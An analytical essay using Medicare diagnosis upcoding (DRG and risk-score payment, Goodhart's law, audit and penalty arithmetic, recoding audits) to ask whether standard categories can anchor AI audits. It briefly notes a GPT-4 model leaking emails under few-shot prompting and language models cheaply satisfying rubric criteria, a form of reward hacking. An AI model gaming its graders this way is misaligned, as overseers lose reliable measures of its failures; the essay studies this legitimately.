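# Can standard categories anchor AI audits? Evidence from diagnosis upcoding in Medicare

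## How diagnosis codes set Medicare payments, and what it means to audit AI by category

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Since 1983 it has paid hospitals by coded diagnosis. Hospital staff summarize each patient's record using codes from a fixed list, and those codes largely determine how much the hospital receives. The private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's members also receive more for people with more serious coded diagnoses. Economists, auditors and prosecutors have therefore spent decades asking how well the codes describe the patients.

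Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a related problem because much of what they want to examine, such as chatbot answers and incident reports, is free text, which is hard to count. Several groups have proposed standard lists of categories for it. By assigning each answer or failure to a category, an auditor can measure how often each kind occurs and whether one system does worse than another. Medicare's experience is relevant to this plan because its diagnosis categories have long had financial consequences, which researchers have studied closely.

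### From a hospital record to a payment

A taxonomy is a fixed list of categories, often arranged in levels. For diagnoses, Medicare uses ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Its three-character categories divide into subcategories and then into codes of up to seven characters. Only codes that are not divided further may go on a claim. An ontology is a taxonomy that also states how its categories relate to one another. One example is SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical concepts, which links pneumonia to the lung as the site of the disease.

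A Medicare payment starts with a doctor examining a patient and writing a note. A coder, who has usually never met the patient, reads the record and picks the ICD codes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) set the rules for this step in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), in force since October. Under these rules, the coder relies on the doctor's statement that a condition exists and does not test it against clinical criteria. An abnormal laboratory result alone does not justify a code, though the coder may ask the doctor whether a diagnosis belongs in the record. A secondary diagnosis counts only if it affected the patient's care, for example by requiring treatment or a longer stay.

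Some coding rules depend on how the doctor words the diagnosis. If a hospital doctor still calls a diagnosis "probable" or "suspected" at discharge, the coder reports it as if it were established. In an outpatient clinic, the coder may not report a diagnosis described that way. When two conditions equally meet the definition of the principal diagnosis and no other rule decides between them, the coder may list either one first, including the one that pays the hospital more.

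The claim then goes to Medicare with one principal diagnosis, the main problem that required inpatient care, and up to 24 secondary ones. Medicare assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), the category that sets the payment. Since 2008 the groups have come in a severity-graded version, the MS-DRGs. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, describes the scheme for fiscal 2026 in MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025). There were 346 base groups. Most of them split into two or three levels, depending on whether the claim listed a complication or comorbidity (a second condition alongside the main one) or a major one, which made 772 groups in all. Each group has a weight, which reflects the average resources that hospitals use to treat Medicare patients in it, according to CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS*. The core of the formula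 is short:

payment for the stay = base rate × DRG weight

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the base rate was $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital. Medicare adjusts the rate for local wages and pays extra to teaching hospitals and for unusually costly stays, among other cases. A hospital's case mix index is the average weight of its stays, so a hospital whose index rises by 5 percent earns about 5 percent more from the core formula for the same number of patients.

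In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a hospital has a base rate of $7,000. The group for pneumonia has a weight of 0.7 without complications, 0.9 with a complication or comorbidity and 1.3 with a major one. A 78-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia and needs oxygen. If her doctor writes "pneumonia, low oxygen", the stay gets the lowest weight and Medicare pays $4,900. If the doctor writes "pneumonia with acute respiratory failure", the coder adds that diagnosis, which counts as a major complication, and Medicare pays $9,100. The patient and her treatment are the same either way. The second note may well be the better one, since low oxygen can amount to respiratory failure and patients with respiratory failure cost more on average, but an auditor can't tell from the claim alone which note was right.

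### From a plan member's diagnoses to a payment

In Medicare Advantage, private plans receive a monthly sum per member. The government pays providers directly only in traditional Medicare. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) sets out how the sum arises. A plan bids the amount for which it would cover an average member, and Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark for the area. The base payment is the bid or the benchmark, whichever is lower. Medicare then adjusts it for the individual:

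monthly payment = base payment × risk score

An average beneficiary has a risk score of 1. The score is the sum of coefficients for age, sex, circumstances such as disability, and the member's hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), which are groups of diagnosis codes that raise the score. The categories are hierarchical because only the most severe of several related conditions counts. CMS estimates the coefficients from traditional Medicare, so the coefficient for heart failure reflects how much more a patient with that code tends to cost there. A plan that bids below its benchmark also receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it must spend on extra benefits. Medicare applies the risk score to the benchmark in that calculation too, so a higher score raises the rebate.

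Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan has a base payment of $1,000 a month and covers a man whose coefficients are 0.40 for age and sex, 0.20 for diabetes and 0.30 for heart failure. His score is 0.90, so the plan receives $900 a month. If someone at the plan then rereads his records and finds a mention of chronic lung disease, which adds 0.20, his score rises to 1.10 and the monthly payment to $1,100. The plan receives $2,400 more over a year, even if the treatment of his lung disease doesn't change.

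In practice, CMS also divides the total by a normalization factor, which keeps the average score at 1 over time, and then reduces the result by 5.9 percent to account for the plans' heavier coding. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy organization KFF, applies both adjustments in an example where a plan finds that a member also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which has a coefficient of 0.186. With a base payment of $12,000 a year, the added diagnosis earns the plan nearly $2,000 more.

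KFF describes two ways that plans find diagnoses beyond those on claims from the doctors who treat their members. A health risk assessment is a questionnaire whose results can add a diagnosis even if the member had no related treatment that year. A chart review is a search through existing medical records, sometimes with AI tools. Doctors in traditional Medicare have much less reason to list every condition, because to be paid they need only the codes that support the services they delivered.

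### What a rise in coded severity can contain

Upcoding means reporting codes that pay more than the patient's condition or the record supports. A coder may take the doctor's statement as sufficient, so if the doctor recorded something false, the code can match the record and still misdescribe the patient. An auditor who only compares codes with records will miss this kind of upcoding.

More complete coding produces the same change in the data. Doctors often treat conditions they never write down in a codable form, so a hospital that starts paying for documentation will record more diagnoses, and each new code may be true. Coding drift is the broader term for any change over time in how people code the same cases, whatever the cause. In hospital payment, it used to be called DRG creep. Coding intensity describes how many diagnoses, and how severe, people code for comparable patients. Analysts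 mostly use it to compare groups, such as members of private plans with people in traditional Medicare.

An invented hospital shows how these overlap. It treats 100 pneumonia patients a year, at the same base rate and weights as before. In the first year 20 of them have a code for a major complication and the other 80 have no complication code at all. Some years later the split is 32 and 68. The average weight has gone from 0.82 to 0.892, and Medicare pays about $50,000 more. Suppose that an all-knowing observer could sort the 12 extra cases:

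- 3 patients really were sicker than their predecessors.
- 4 had a complication that doctors used to treat without naming it.
- 3 came from a looser but defensible definition of respiratory failure.
- 2 had no such complication.

The last nine are all coding drift, because the hospital would have coded the same patients differently in the first year. Only the last two are clearly upcoding. Reasonable doctors may disagree about the three in the middle. All 12 look alike on the claims.

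MedPAC lists fuller documentation and fraudulent data among the causes of higher coding intensity in private plans, but in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) it judges that separating all the causes is in many cases impossible with the available data. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, uses "upcoding" for plans' raising of risk scores in general, while KFF notes that higher intensity is not necessarily fraudulent. MedPAC's estimate that coding will add $22 billion to plan payments in 2026 is an estimate of coding intensity, not of fraud alone.

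There is a further wrinkle, which I think matters as much for AI audits as fraud does.

Medicare can overpay a plan even if every diagnosis code is accurate. CMS set the payment coefficients using data from traditional Medicare, where doctors leave many conditions uncoded. A plan that codes everything its members have will therefore give them higher risk scores than identical people would get in traditional Medicare. The payment for a category, or its meaning in a comparison, depends on how thoroughly people recorded that category in the data used to set the scale.

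### From an AI output to an audit finding

An audit by category follows the same steps as a Medicare claim. It starts with a piece of free text, either something an AI system wrote or a description of something it did. A mapper (a person or another model) assigns the text to a category. The auditor then counts the assignments and turns the counts into a finding, such as a failure rate, a grade or a ranking.

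When an AI tool reads a doctor's note and suggests ICD codes, the category is part of its output. An auditor might count how often the tool suggests a code that raises a risk score and how often the record supports that code. But the tool still has to turn words into a valid code, and models can fail at this. *MTDiag* (2026), a collection of diagnostic cases for testing language models, reports that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, confidently invented identifiers when asked for standard ones. MedGemma is a small model from 2025, so the result may not apply to the best models of late 2026. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) describes one way around the problem, a system that lets the model look terms up in the official vocabulary. A lookup can ensure that a code exists, though the code may still be wrong for the patient.

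*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of health records, shows how many decisions go into a careful mapper. Its pipeline discards any SNOMED CT identifier the language model proposes and matches the names of diagnoses in four passes, each handling only the names the previous one left unmatched. The first pass looks for an exact match with an official description, the second uses a published map from ICD codes to SNOMED CT, and the third accepts near-identical spellings with a similarity of at least 0.95. The fourth converts the name into a vector and takes the closest concept if the similarity is at least 0.70. Changing this last cut-off would alter the category counts even if the records stayed the same, because a stricter one would leave more diagnoses without a category and a looser one would put more in the wrong category.

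An audit by category also needs a rule for answers that fit no category. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) translated models' free-text answers into entries of Orphanet, a catalog of rare diseases, and excluded the names that matched no entry. The exclusion was meant to keep the evaluation reproducible, which is a fair reason, but it can change the measured accuracy. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 that match no entry. Its accuracy is 60 percent if the ten count as errors and 67 percent if they are excluded.

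A rubric works differently. It is a list of criteria, such as "advises the patient to seek urgent care", and a judge marks an AI's answer as meeting or failing each one. The judge is often another model, and developers also use such marks to train models. Each criterion is a small category with two or three values, and the total is the finding. A close relative of this set-up is *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), in which language models answered 46 questions about each of 50 hospital discharge summaries, and a clinician answered the same questions. The summaries came from hospital records, so this was a test of the judges and not of AI-written answers. The usual measure of agreement in such tests is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

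κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Every model's kappa was below 0.6, the level the benchmark treats as good. The models recognized "yes" cases well but handled "unclear" badly, and when a model answered "no", the clinician agreed only 33 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model. This is a problem for an auditor because "no" and "unclear" are the answers that would lead to a finding. The clinician rated the summaries 79 percent complete on average, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have looked fairly accurate despite having a kappa of zero. Some of the tested models were small, such as Qwen 2.5-7B, and stronger judges may do better.

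With incidents, the categories are more of the problem. Suppose a user tricks a company's chatbot into revealing another customer's address. One reader might file the report under privacy because personal data leaked, and another under security because someone attacked the system. Both would be correct, so if the list allows only one category per incident, the company's privacy record depends on who files the report.

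### The case for standard categories

Standard categories may still be a good idea, because auditing without them causes problems too. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, point out that at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk already exist. Regulators cannot readily compare audits that use different taxonomies, clients cannot see what an audit covered, and auditors keep redefining terms that others have already defined. *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, an open vocabulary, is based on a similar argument, that common terms help the different parties in AI development share knowledge.

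Standard categories also let auditors add up results from many tests and let software do part of the checking. In ICD-10-CM, for example, CMS and NCHS treat a code as invalid if it lacks a required character, and they forbid certain pairs of codes for conditions that cannot occur together, such as the congenital and acquired forms of the same disease. A program can catch such errors in millions of claims at almost no cost, but it will not catch a valid code for a disease the patient does not have.

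The Eticas taxonomy is one of the more developed attempts to bring these advantages to AI. Eticas is an audit firm, so the benefits it describes are those of its own product. Each risk has a permanent web identifier, a definition and cross-references to other frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act. Eticas listed 14 of these frameworks for version 1.4.0, and version 3.0.0, from July 2026, has 18. The current version contains 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 active subcategories, of which 32 are public.

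Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that naming a risk is the easy part, and they show how one risk, the leakage of personal information, gets a grade. They used published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. The tests placed email addresses in the model's context and measured how often it disclosed them. The model never disclosed them when asked directly, but it did so 51 percent of the time after one example of a model disclosing such data and 84 percent of the time after three. Fixed thresholds turned these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The grade follows the worst result, so it was an E, the lowest.

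Reporting the three rates separately is useful because an average would have hidden that the model's caution collapsed under light pressure. The scheme also makes missing tests visible. If the taxonomy lists a way for data to leak and nobody has built a test for it, the entry has an empty slot. An auditor working without a list could easily miss that gap.

Audits that use the same risk identifier can still report very different severities. Eticas claims only that audits by different practitioners remain comparable "at the conceptual level" even if their tests differ. Two auditors who examined GPT-4-0314 for leakage would be assessing the same risk, but if one asked only directly and the other supplied three examples, the first would report a severity of 1 and the second a severity of 5. To compare the results, a reader needs the tests and the thresholds, and Eticas keeps most of its thresholds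 private.

Cross-references have similar limits. The published entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has ten links to eight frameworks. Nine are "close" matches, one is "broad" and none is exact. Galdon Clavell and colleagues chose these labels deliberately, because a harm differs from a legal duty to assess harms. A count under one framework therefore does not convert directly into a count under another. Categories also change between versions. Version 3.0.0 renamed the leakage entry and widened it to cover confidential business data, and the old identifier redirects to the new one. Someone tracking the category across versions could see a rise that came only from the wider definition, a form of coding drift. Eticas guards against this by tying each audit to the version it used.

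The problems so far arise even when whoever maps cases to categories is honest, and clearer definitions, published thresholds and second readers can reduce them. In Medicare, hospitals and insurance plans also have a financial stake in the result. A hospital earns more from a severe code, a plan earns more from an extra one, and both influence what goes into the record. If a grade could decide a contract or a regulator's approval, an AI developer would usually want the opposite, fewer and milder failures. It might also influence the text that the auditor reads, the choice of tests or the model that does the mapping. Does the mapping from cases to categories stay reliable when someone gains or loses by it?

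## Theory of why categories with consequences get gamed

Warnings that hospitals would adapt their coding to payment are older than Medicare's national payment system. In 1981 the physician Donald Simborg published *DRG Creep*, a case report of a new phenomenon that he wrote "is expected to occur". He defined it as "a deliberate and systematic shift in a hospital's reported case mix" to obtain higher payment (quoted in Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016, *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system*).

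Hardly any hospital had worked under DRG payment when Simborg wrote. Before Congress made it national policy in 1983, 26 hospitals in New Jersey had used it for two years, along with a smaller number in Maryland, according to *DRG Payment and the Use of Medical Technology*, a 1983 chapter from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Researchers at Yale had designed the groups for monitoring the quality and use of hospital care, and the underlying diagnosis codes came from research statistics on disease and death. According to the *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), by the federal health department's inspector general, the choice of one code over another had made little difference to a mass of research data, but from October 1983 it affected how Medicare divided $27 billion a year among hospitals.

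If Simborg's article was right, coded severity should have risen once codes began to affect payment, and risen most where an extra code raised payment most. Coding errors should have raised payment more often than they lowered it. Facts that hospitals record for other reasons, such as deaths, should have changed less than the codes.

However, the evidence that would confirm this depends on how creep is defined. The HHS Office of Inspector General reserved "DRG creep" for improper influence on coding, such as reporting a disease that the patient did not have. It used "optimization" for a legitimate choice between two valid principal diagnoses, even though that also costs Medicare more. Anthun and colleagues report that the Norwegian agency responsible for DRGs defines creep as more complete coding that raises the case mix index. The average index of US hospitals rose from 1.1389 in fiscal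 1984 to a preliminary 1.2066 in fiscal 1986. That rise is consistent with any of these definitions, but part of it came from some services moving to outpatient care, which isn't creep.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the ways a proxy fails

Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that any pattern seen in statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to guide decisions about society, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two as independent discoveries.

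Goodhart's law concerns the breakdown of a correlation. Diagnosis codes that once predicted costs may stop predicting them after Medicare starts basing payments on the codes. Campbell's law also covers harm to the underlying activity, as when a medical record full of diagnoses recorded for payment becomes a worse guide for the next doctor.

Neither law explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each involving a goal the regulator cares about and a proxy the regulator can measure.

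Two of the mechanisms need only selection. In the regressional variant, selecting the cases with the highest proxy values also selects for errors that inflate the proxy. Suppose that 80 percent of the variation in hospitals' coded severity reflects real differences between patients and the rest is noise. Hospitals that code 20 points above average will then treat patients who are, on average, only 16 points sicker than the norm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can use Bayes's rule to discount the high values. The discount corrects the estimate but doesn't remove the noise, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable.

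In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the proxy works differently. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A Medicare claim has a similar limit, because it holds at most 24 secondary diagnoses. The number of diagnoses gives some indication of how sick patients are when they have three or four, but it can't distinguish very sick patients from dying ones once the list is full.

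The harm from selecting on a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selection does little harm. If they have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. An auditor who looks only at the top of a ranking would want to know which distribution the errors follow.

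Causal failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place many windmills may find that the windmills have slowed the wind. Similarly, suppose Medicare told hospitals to screen every patient for malnutrition. If doctors had previously recorded only the striking cases, which were expensive, the code would now also cover mild cases and would predict lower costs than before, even if everyone involved were honest.

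Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant name one form after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In this form, the regulator changes an agent's goals by paying for the proxy. The agent then looks for a way to raise the proxy through a factor that was constant or unobserved when the regulator worked out how the proxy related to the goal. Thoroughness of documentation in Medicare Advantage fits this description well, because the payment formula did not account for it and private plans could increase it without any change in patients' health.

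Statistical repairs are quite effective against the other mechanisms. For example, Medicare can discount noisy values or re-estimate its payment weights after a policy change. But an adversary treats each repair as another rule to work around, so the payer also has to consider how much money a false code brings in.

### When an unsupported code pays

That calculation takes only a few lines. A coder, or the coder's employer, gains G from a code that the record does not support. Medicare audits the code with probability p. An audit always finds the error, and the coder then repays G plus a penalty F. The expected profit is

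(1 − p) × G − p × F

so the unsupported code pays whenever

G > p × (G + F)

With no penalty (F = 0), an unsupported code is profitable on average unless an audit is certain, because the worst outcome is returning money that was never due. The penalty that reduces the expected profit to zero is G × (1 − p) / p, where G is the gain from the code and p is the chance of an audit. For a lung disease code worth $2,400 a year and a 5 percent chance of audit, that penalty is $45,600, or 19 times the gain.

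Many codes submitted in practice are arguable, which makes deterrence harder. If an auditor would reject a code only one time in five, the chance of losing the money falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the break-even penalty rises to 99 times the gain. A penalty of 20 times the gain would stop the plainly false codes but leave the arguable ones profitable. A much larger penalty might stop those too, but it would also discourage doctors from recording true conditions that were thinly documented.

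*The Effects of Audits and Fines on Upcoding in Neonatology* (Gross, Juerges and Wiesen, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on penalties. Participants reported birth weights and earned money according to the German payment scale for newborn care. Audits with a low chance of detection reduced false reports only when combined with fines, as the formula implies. Raising the chance of an audit helped only if participants could not switch to a less profitable kind of false report that audits would miss.

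The formula is too simple because it assumes coders care only about money. Jürges found that upcoding of German births increased with both the financial incentive and how unhealthy the baby was for its weight. Doctors and midwives apparently found it easier to cheat when the extra money matched the care they expected to give. An audit aimed at the most profitable codes could therefore miss some of the upcoding.

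It also takes the chance of an audit as given. In *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (2008), the economists Michael Kuhn and Luigi Siciliani let the purchaser choose both the chance of an audit and the price. A provider can increase demand by improving quality or inflate the activity it reports, and a higher price rewards both. A purchaser that cuts the price to discourage upcoding therefore risks reducing quality too.

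Kuhn and Siciliani also ask whether the purchaser can commit to an audit policy in advance. Commitment is difficult because audits cost money and find little once providers expect them and code honestly, so the purchaser is tempted to skip them. The consequences depend on how quality and manipulation combine in the reported figures. If the two are added together and the purchaser sets the price, the purchaser does equally well with or without commitment, although it pays a higher price without it. If they are multiplied, a purchaser without commitment audits more, gets lower quality and ends up worse off. Kuhn and Siciliani (2013), in *Manipulation and auditing of public sector contracts*, add that without commitment, the purchaser audits more intensively as reported activity rises. A provider can therefore reduce auditing by reporting less, which it does partly by lowering real quality.

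Payment systems with finer categories still need audits. Mougeot and Naegelen (2018) studied systems that split groups of patients by severity, as Medicare's does. They proved that without audits, no set of prices can both deter upcoding and ensure that sicker patients receive more intensive treatment. With audits, splitting a group can work if enough of the patients have low severity.

How much an audit deters also depends on which money it recovers. Suppose a plan submits 100,000 diagnosis codes worth $2,400 each, and the records do not support 10,000 of them. The plan has received $24 million too much. Medicare samples 200 codes at random and finds 20 unsupported, the number expected on average.

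| What the plan repays | Repayment | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Only the errors in the sample | $48,000 | $23,952,000 |
| The sample's error rate, applied to all codes | $24,000,000 | $0 |
| The same, at the low end of the margin of error | about $14,000,000 | about $10,000,000 |

If a plan repays only the errors found in the sample, the audit costs it almost nothing. Each code has a 0.2 percent chance of being sampled, so removing the expected profit from a false code would take a penalty of 499 times the gain. Extrapolating the sample's error rate to all the plan's codes removes the whole profit, on average, without any penalty. But a sample of 200 gives an imprecise estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14 percent for an error rate of 10 percent. An auditor who bills only the low end to avoid overcharging leaves the plan with a good part of the money.

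Even full extrapolation doesn't remove the expected profit from upcoding if Medicare audits only some plans. A plan with a one in ten chance of audit expects to keep 90 percent of the overpayment, so cancelling the expected profit would require a penalty of nine times the overpayment on top of repaying it.

When CMS proposed extrapolation for Medicare Advantage, the American Academy of Actuaries made the serious objection that nobody had audited the traditional Medicare data behind the payment formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment* (2012). If heart failure adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, but one in ten people with the code in traditional Medicare does not have the disease and costs nothing extra, the formula will value the code at about $2,700. A plan that lost all its unsupported codes in an audit would then receive about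 $2,700 for each remaining member with the code, though each adds $3,000 in costs. Auditing one group more strictly than the group used to set the scale can therefore leave honest coders underpaid.

### Adapting to a rule, and neglecting what it leaves out

Audits respond to false codes after the fact, but a payer can also try to allow for gaming in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) models people who see a published rule and change their reported features whenever a better outcome is worth the effort or expense. The rule maker anticipates this and picks the rule that will classify people correctly after they have adapted. For example, suppose a payer wants to pay extra for patients with a true severity of 6 or more, and knows that hospitals will find it worthwhile to document up to 2 additional points. Setting the threshold at 8 works if every hospital adds the points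 it needs. But a hospital that reports honestly gets nothing extra for a patient at 7, so it has to exaggerate to receive the payment the payer intended. The 5.9 percent that CMS takes off all private plans' risk scores has the same weakness, since it applies equally to plans that code lightly and plans that code heavily.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified a way that incentives can do harm even if every report is true. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an employee divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for time, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with a weak incentive or a fixed wage. A doctor who has twenty minutes with a patient and earns more for each documented condition may spend more of that time documenting. The patient then gets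 less of the doctor's attention even if all the codes are accurate, so checking the codes more carefully would not reveal the loss. Similarly, an AI developer that expects a grade on 70 listed risks has a reason to move engineers away from an unlisted risk, and checking its reports on the listed risks would not reveal that either.

### Categories built to resist gaming

Another option is to design the taxonomy so that it offers fewer opportunities. The developers of the HCC model, which Medicare has used to pay private plans since 2004, tried this quite deliberately. Pope, Kautter and colleagues, in *Risk Adjustment of Medicare Capitation Payments Using the CMS-HCC Model* (2004), set out ten principles for it. Several are about incentives:

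- Each category should describe a reasonably specific condition, which leaves less room for judgment.
- Vague codes belong with the less severe, lower-paying categories, so that precise coding pays.
- Repeating a code, or adding close relatives of it, should not raise the payment.
- Recording an additional diagnosis should never lower the payment.
- Categories that are especially open to discretion should not affect payment at all.

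The other principles are mostly statistical or logical. For instance, categories should predict costs and contain enough patients for a stable estimate. The developers applied some principles without exception, including the one that an extra diagnosis must never reduce payment. This rule protects doctors who document thoroughly, but it also gives plans a financial incentive to report more codes and never fewer.

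The last principle, which CMS invoked again in its later V28 revision, had the largest effect. The developers sorted more than 15,000 diagnosis codes into 804 groups and then into 189 broader categories. They excluded 88 of these categories from payment because the diagnoses were vague, discretionary, minor or short-lived, did not add to costs, or were defined by procedures or equipment. They dropped osteoarthritis because doctors differ over when to treat or code it, and appendicitis because surgery usually resolves it. Further cuts, partly to reduce the reporting burden, left 70 categories. For coronary artery disease, the final model kept heart attacks and angina but dropped chronic conditions such as coronary atherosclerosis.

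Osteoarthritis is a real disease, and leaving it out does not make it cheaper to treat. Pope and colleagues acknowledged that excluding discretionary codes can weaken the prediction of costs. On average the loss may be small. Age, sex and a few other personal facts explained 1.69 percent of the variation in patients' costs, and adding heart failure alone raised this to 4.11 percent. With 30 categories the model reached 90 percent of the explanatory power that it had with 101. (The 101-category version explained 11.2 percent and the final model 9.8 percent, but the figures come from different years of data, so the gap does not measure the effect of the last cuts.)

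These averages do not show who bears the loss. A plan whose members have many serious but excluded diseases is paid too little for them, and Pope and colleagues warned that such members might not be well served. An AI auditor would face a similar choice about whether to include a category such as "subtly misleading answer". Dropping it would make the audit more reliable, because readers will disagree about it and a developer can contest every case, but the audit would then miss an important way chatbots fail.

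The cuts also left some discretion in place. Malnutrition stayed in the model and added $3,818 to a member's predicted costs for the following year, about twice the $1,885 added by a heart attack. Both figures may well be right as averages, but a heart attack is hard to invent, while deciding whether a thin patient is malnourished takes judgment. CMS also planned to audit only whether the record contained the diagnosis and whether the coder had followed the rules, without asking for clinical evidence such as test results.

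### Valid codes that misdescribe the patient

An audit of that kind accepts any diagnosis that a doctor wrote down. Stummer (2026) argues in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* that such codes can mislead even if nobody has broken a rule. In one example, a German family doctor sees a patient with borderline blood pressure that does not yet need medication. The doctor has to enter a code, and "essential hypertension" is the closest one available. It also justifies the follow-up visit for billing, and leaving it out could prompt a query from the regional association that handles doctors' payments. The entry looks exactly like that of a patient with clear hypertension. If many doctors do this, the disease will appear more common than it is, and an AI system that learns from the data will inherit the error.

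Stummer proposes attaching a "coding fidelity score" to each code as it enters an AI system. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the code reflects the patient's condition rather than administrative convenience. It has three inputs:

- how common the condition is among people of the patient's age, sex and similar characteristics
- whether the patient's other codes support or contradict it
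- how the institution has coded in the past

The system would keep every record, and a developer could give low-scoring codes less weight in training.

Nobody has tested the proposal. Stummer presents it as a design idea, draws mainly on German outpatient care and cautions that hospitals and American payers may face different pressures. The score would also need reliable estimates of how common each disease is. If those estimates came from claims, and most doctors overcoded hypertension, the inflated rate would look normal and false codes would score well. A correct diagnosis of heart failure in a young woman might score badly because the disease is rare at her age. If money depended on the score, a plan could raise it by adding related codes that count toward it. Stummer also suggests keeping a clinical description of the patient alongside the billing codes, which seems more promising as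 long as the description isn't derived from the codes.

### When categories should stay honest

The simplest safeguard against gaming is for nobody to have a stake in how cases are classified. Coders will still make mistakes, but they will have no incentive to favor one side. Before 1983, diagnosis codes were used mostly for research statistics, so almost nobody had a stake in them. That changed as soon as Medicare based payments on them. A list of AI incidents kept by researchers could become biased in the same way if regulators began to base fines on it.

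When someone has a stake in the category, an independent coder helps, but the evidence the coder relies on has to be independent too. Spika and Zweifel (2019), in *Buying efficiency*, model a hospital in which both the chief physician and the management can upcode, and the amount of distortion depends on how the two make decisions together. An outside coder who relied on the physician's note would remove only part of the problem. For the same reason, an independent auditor who categorizes an AI system's failures offers little protection if the developer chooses which transcripts to hand over.

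Narrow definitions reduce the number of arguable cases, which are hard to deter with penalties. They also limit what the categories can describe, as the HCC model shows.

Finally, categories should resist gaming when they are hard to falsify. If faking a case costs C, an unsupported code pays only when G exceeds C + p × (G + F), so a high C can deter cheating even when audits are rare. Writing "respiratory failure" in a note takes seconds, whereas putting a patient on a ventilator requires staff and equipment and endangers the patient. Tying payment to the ventilator would make false claims harder, but it would also reward hospitals for using ventilators. Pope and colleagues excluded categories defined by procedures or equipment because they wanted payment to depend on illness, not services. For a language model trained against a rubric, C is close to zero because writing a sentence that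 satisfies a criterion takes almost no compute.

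## Audits that reread the medical record

The most direct way to check a diagnosis code is to code the medical record again, which auditors call re-abstraction. An independent coder reads the record without seeing the codes the hospital submitted, and the auditor compares the two sets. Federal investigators used this method on hospital bills from as early as 1985, so it provides some of the first direct evidence on whether coding errors favored the hospitals.

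### Recoding one payment group

Lockwood (1992), in *DRG 296 Validation Update*, describes a small audit in enough detail to follow each step. It was one of a series that David Hsia, a physician and lawyer, oversaw for the federal health department's inspector general. It covered only DRG 296, a group mostly for dehydration and similar disorders, where an earlier audit had found an unusually high error rate.

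The auditors drew a random sample of 106 stays from the 191,509 that Medicare had paid for in this group in 1988. They asked the hospitals for complete records and had to subpoena four of them. Coders from the American Medical Record Association then chose the codes that each record supported, without knowing the original codes or group. They had instructions to ignore marginal problems and honest differences of judgment, so the error rate they found is probably an underestimate. Further checks tested whether the new coding was reproducible.

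Eleven of the 106 stays, or 10.4 percent, belonged in a different group. Four had a mis-specified diagnosis. The other seven had their diagnoses in the wrong order, and the first diagnosis largely determines the group.

The last step is to check the direction of the errors. Careless coders should cause both overpayments and underpayments, while coders trying to raise payment should cause mostly overpayments. In 1985, 75 percent of the errors in DRG 296 resulted in overpayments to the hospital, by a projected $19.9 million nationally. In 1988, only five of the eleven errors did, and Medicare underpaid hospitals by a projected $14.7 million.

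The 1985 result, but not the 1988 one, fits the prediction that errors would favor hospitals once codes affected payment. But eleven errors are very few, and the standard error Lockwood reports implies a 95 percent range from about $13 million overpaid to more than $40 million underpaid. The report's summary and main text are inconsistent about whether the change in direction since 1985 was statistically significant. The evidence on overall accuracy is firmer. Across all groups, the share of stays with an error that changed the DRG fell from 20.8 percent in 1985 to 14.7 percent in 1988, a statistically significant drop.

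### Sicker patients or different coding?

An error rate for one year doesn't explain why the case mix index kept rising. In *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, Carter and Ginsburg (1985) made the first attempt to explain the rise, without rereading any medical records. They compared Medicare bills from 1981 and fiscal 1984, along with coded summaries of hospital stays from the years between. The index had risen 8.4 percent. Changes in medical practice accounted for 2.1 percentage points and the aging of patients for none. Carter and Ginsburg attributed the remaining 6.2 points to documentation and coding. This remainder is weak evidence, because it also includes any real change in patients that the data failed to capture. Carter and Ginsburg also could not tell whether hospitals had made a one-time adjustment or had begun a lasting inflation of the index.

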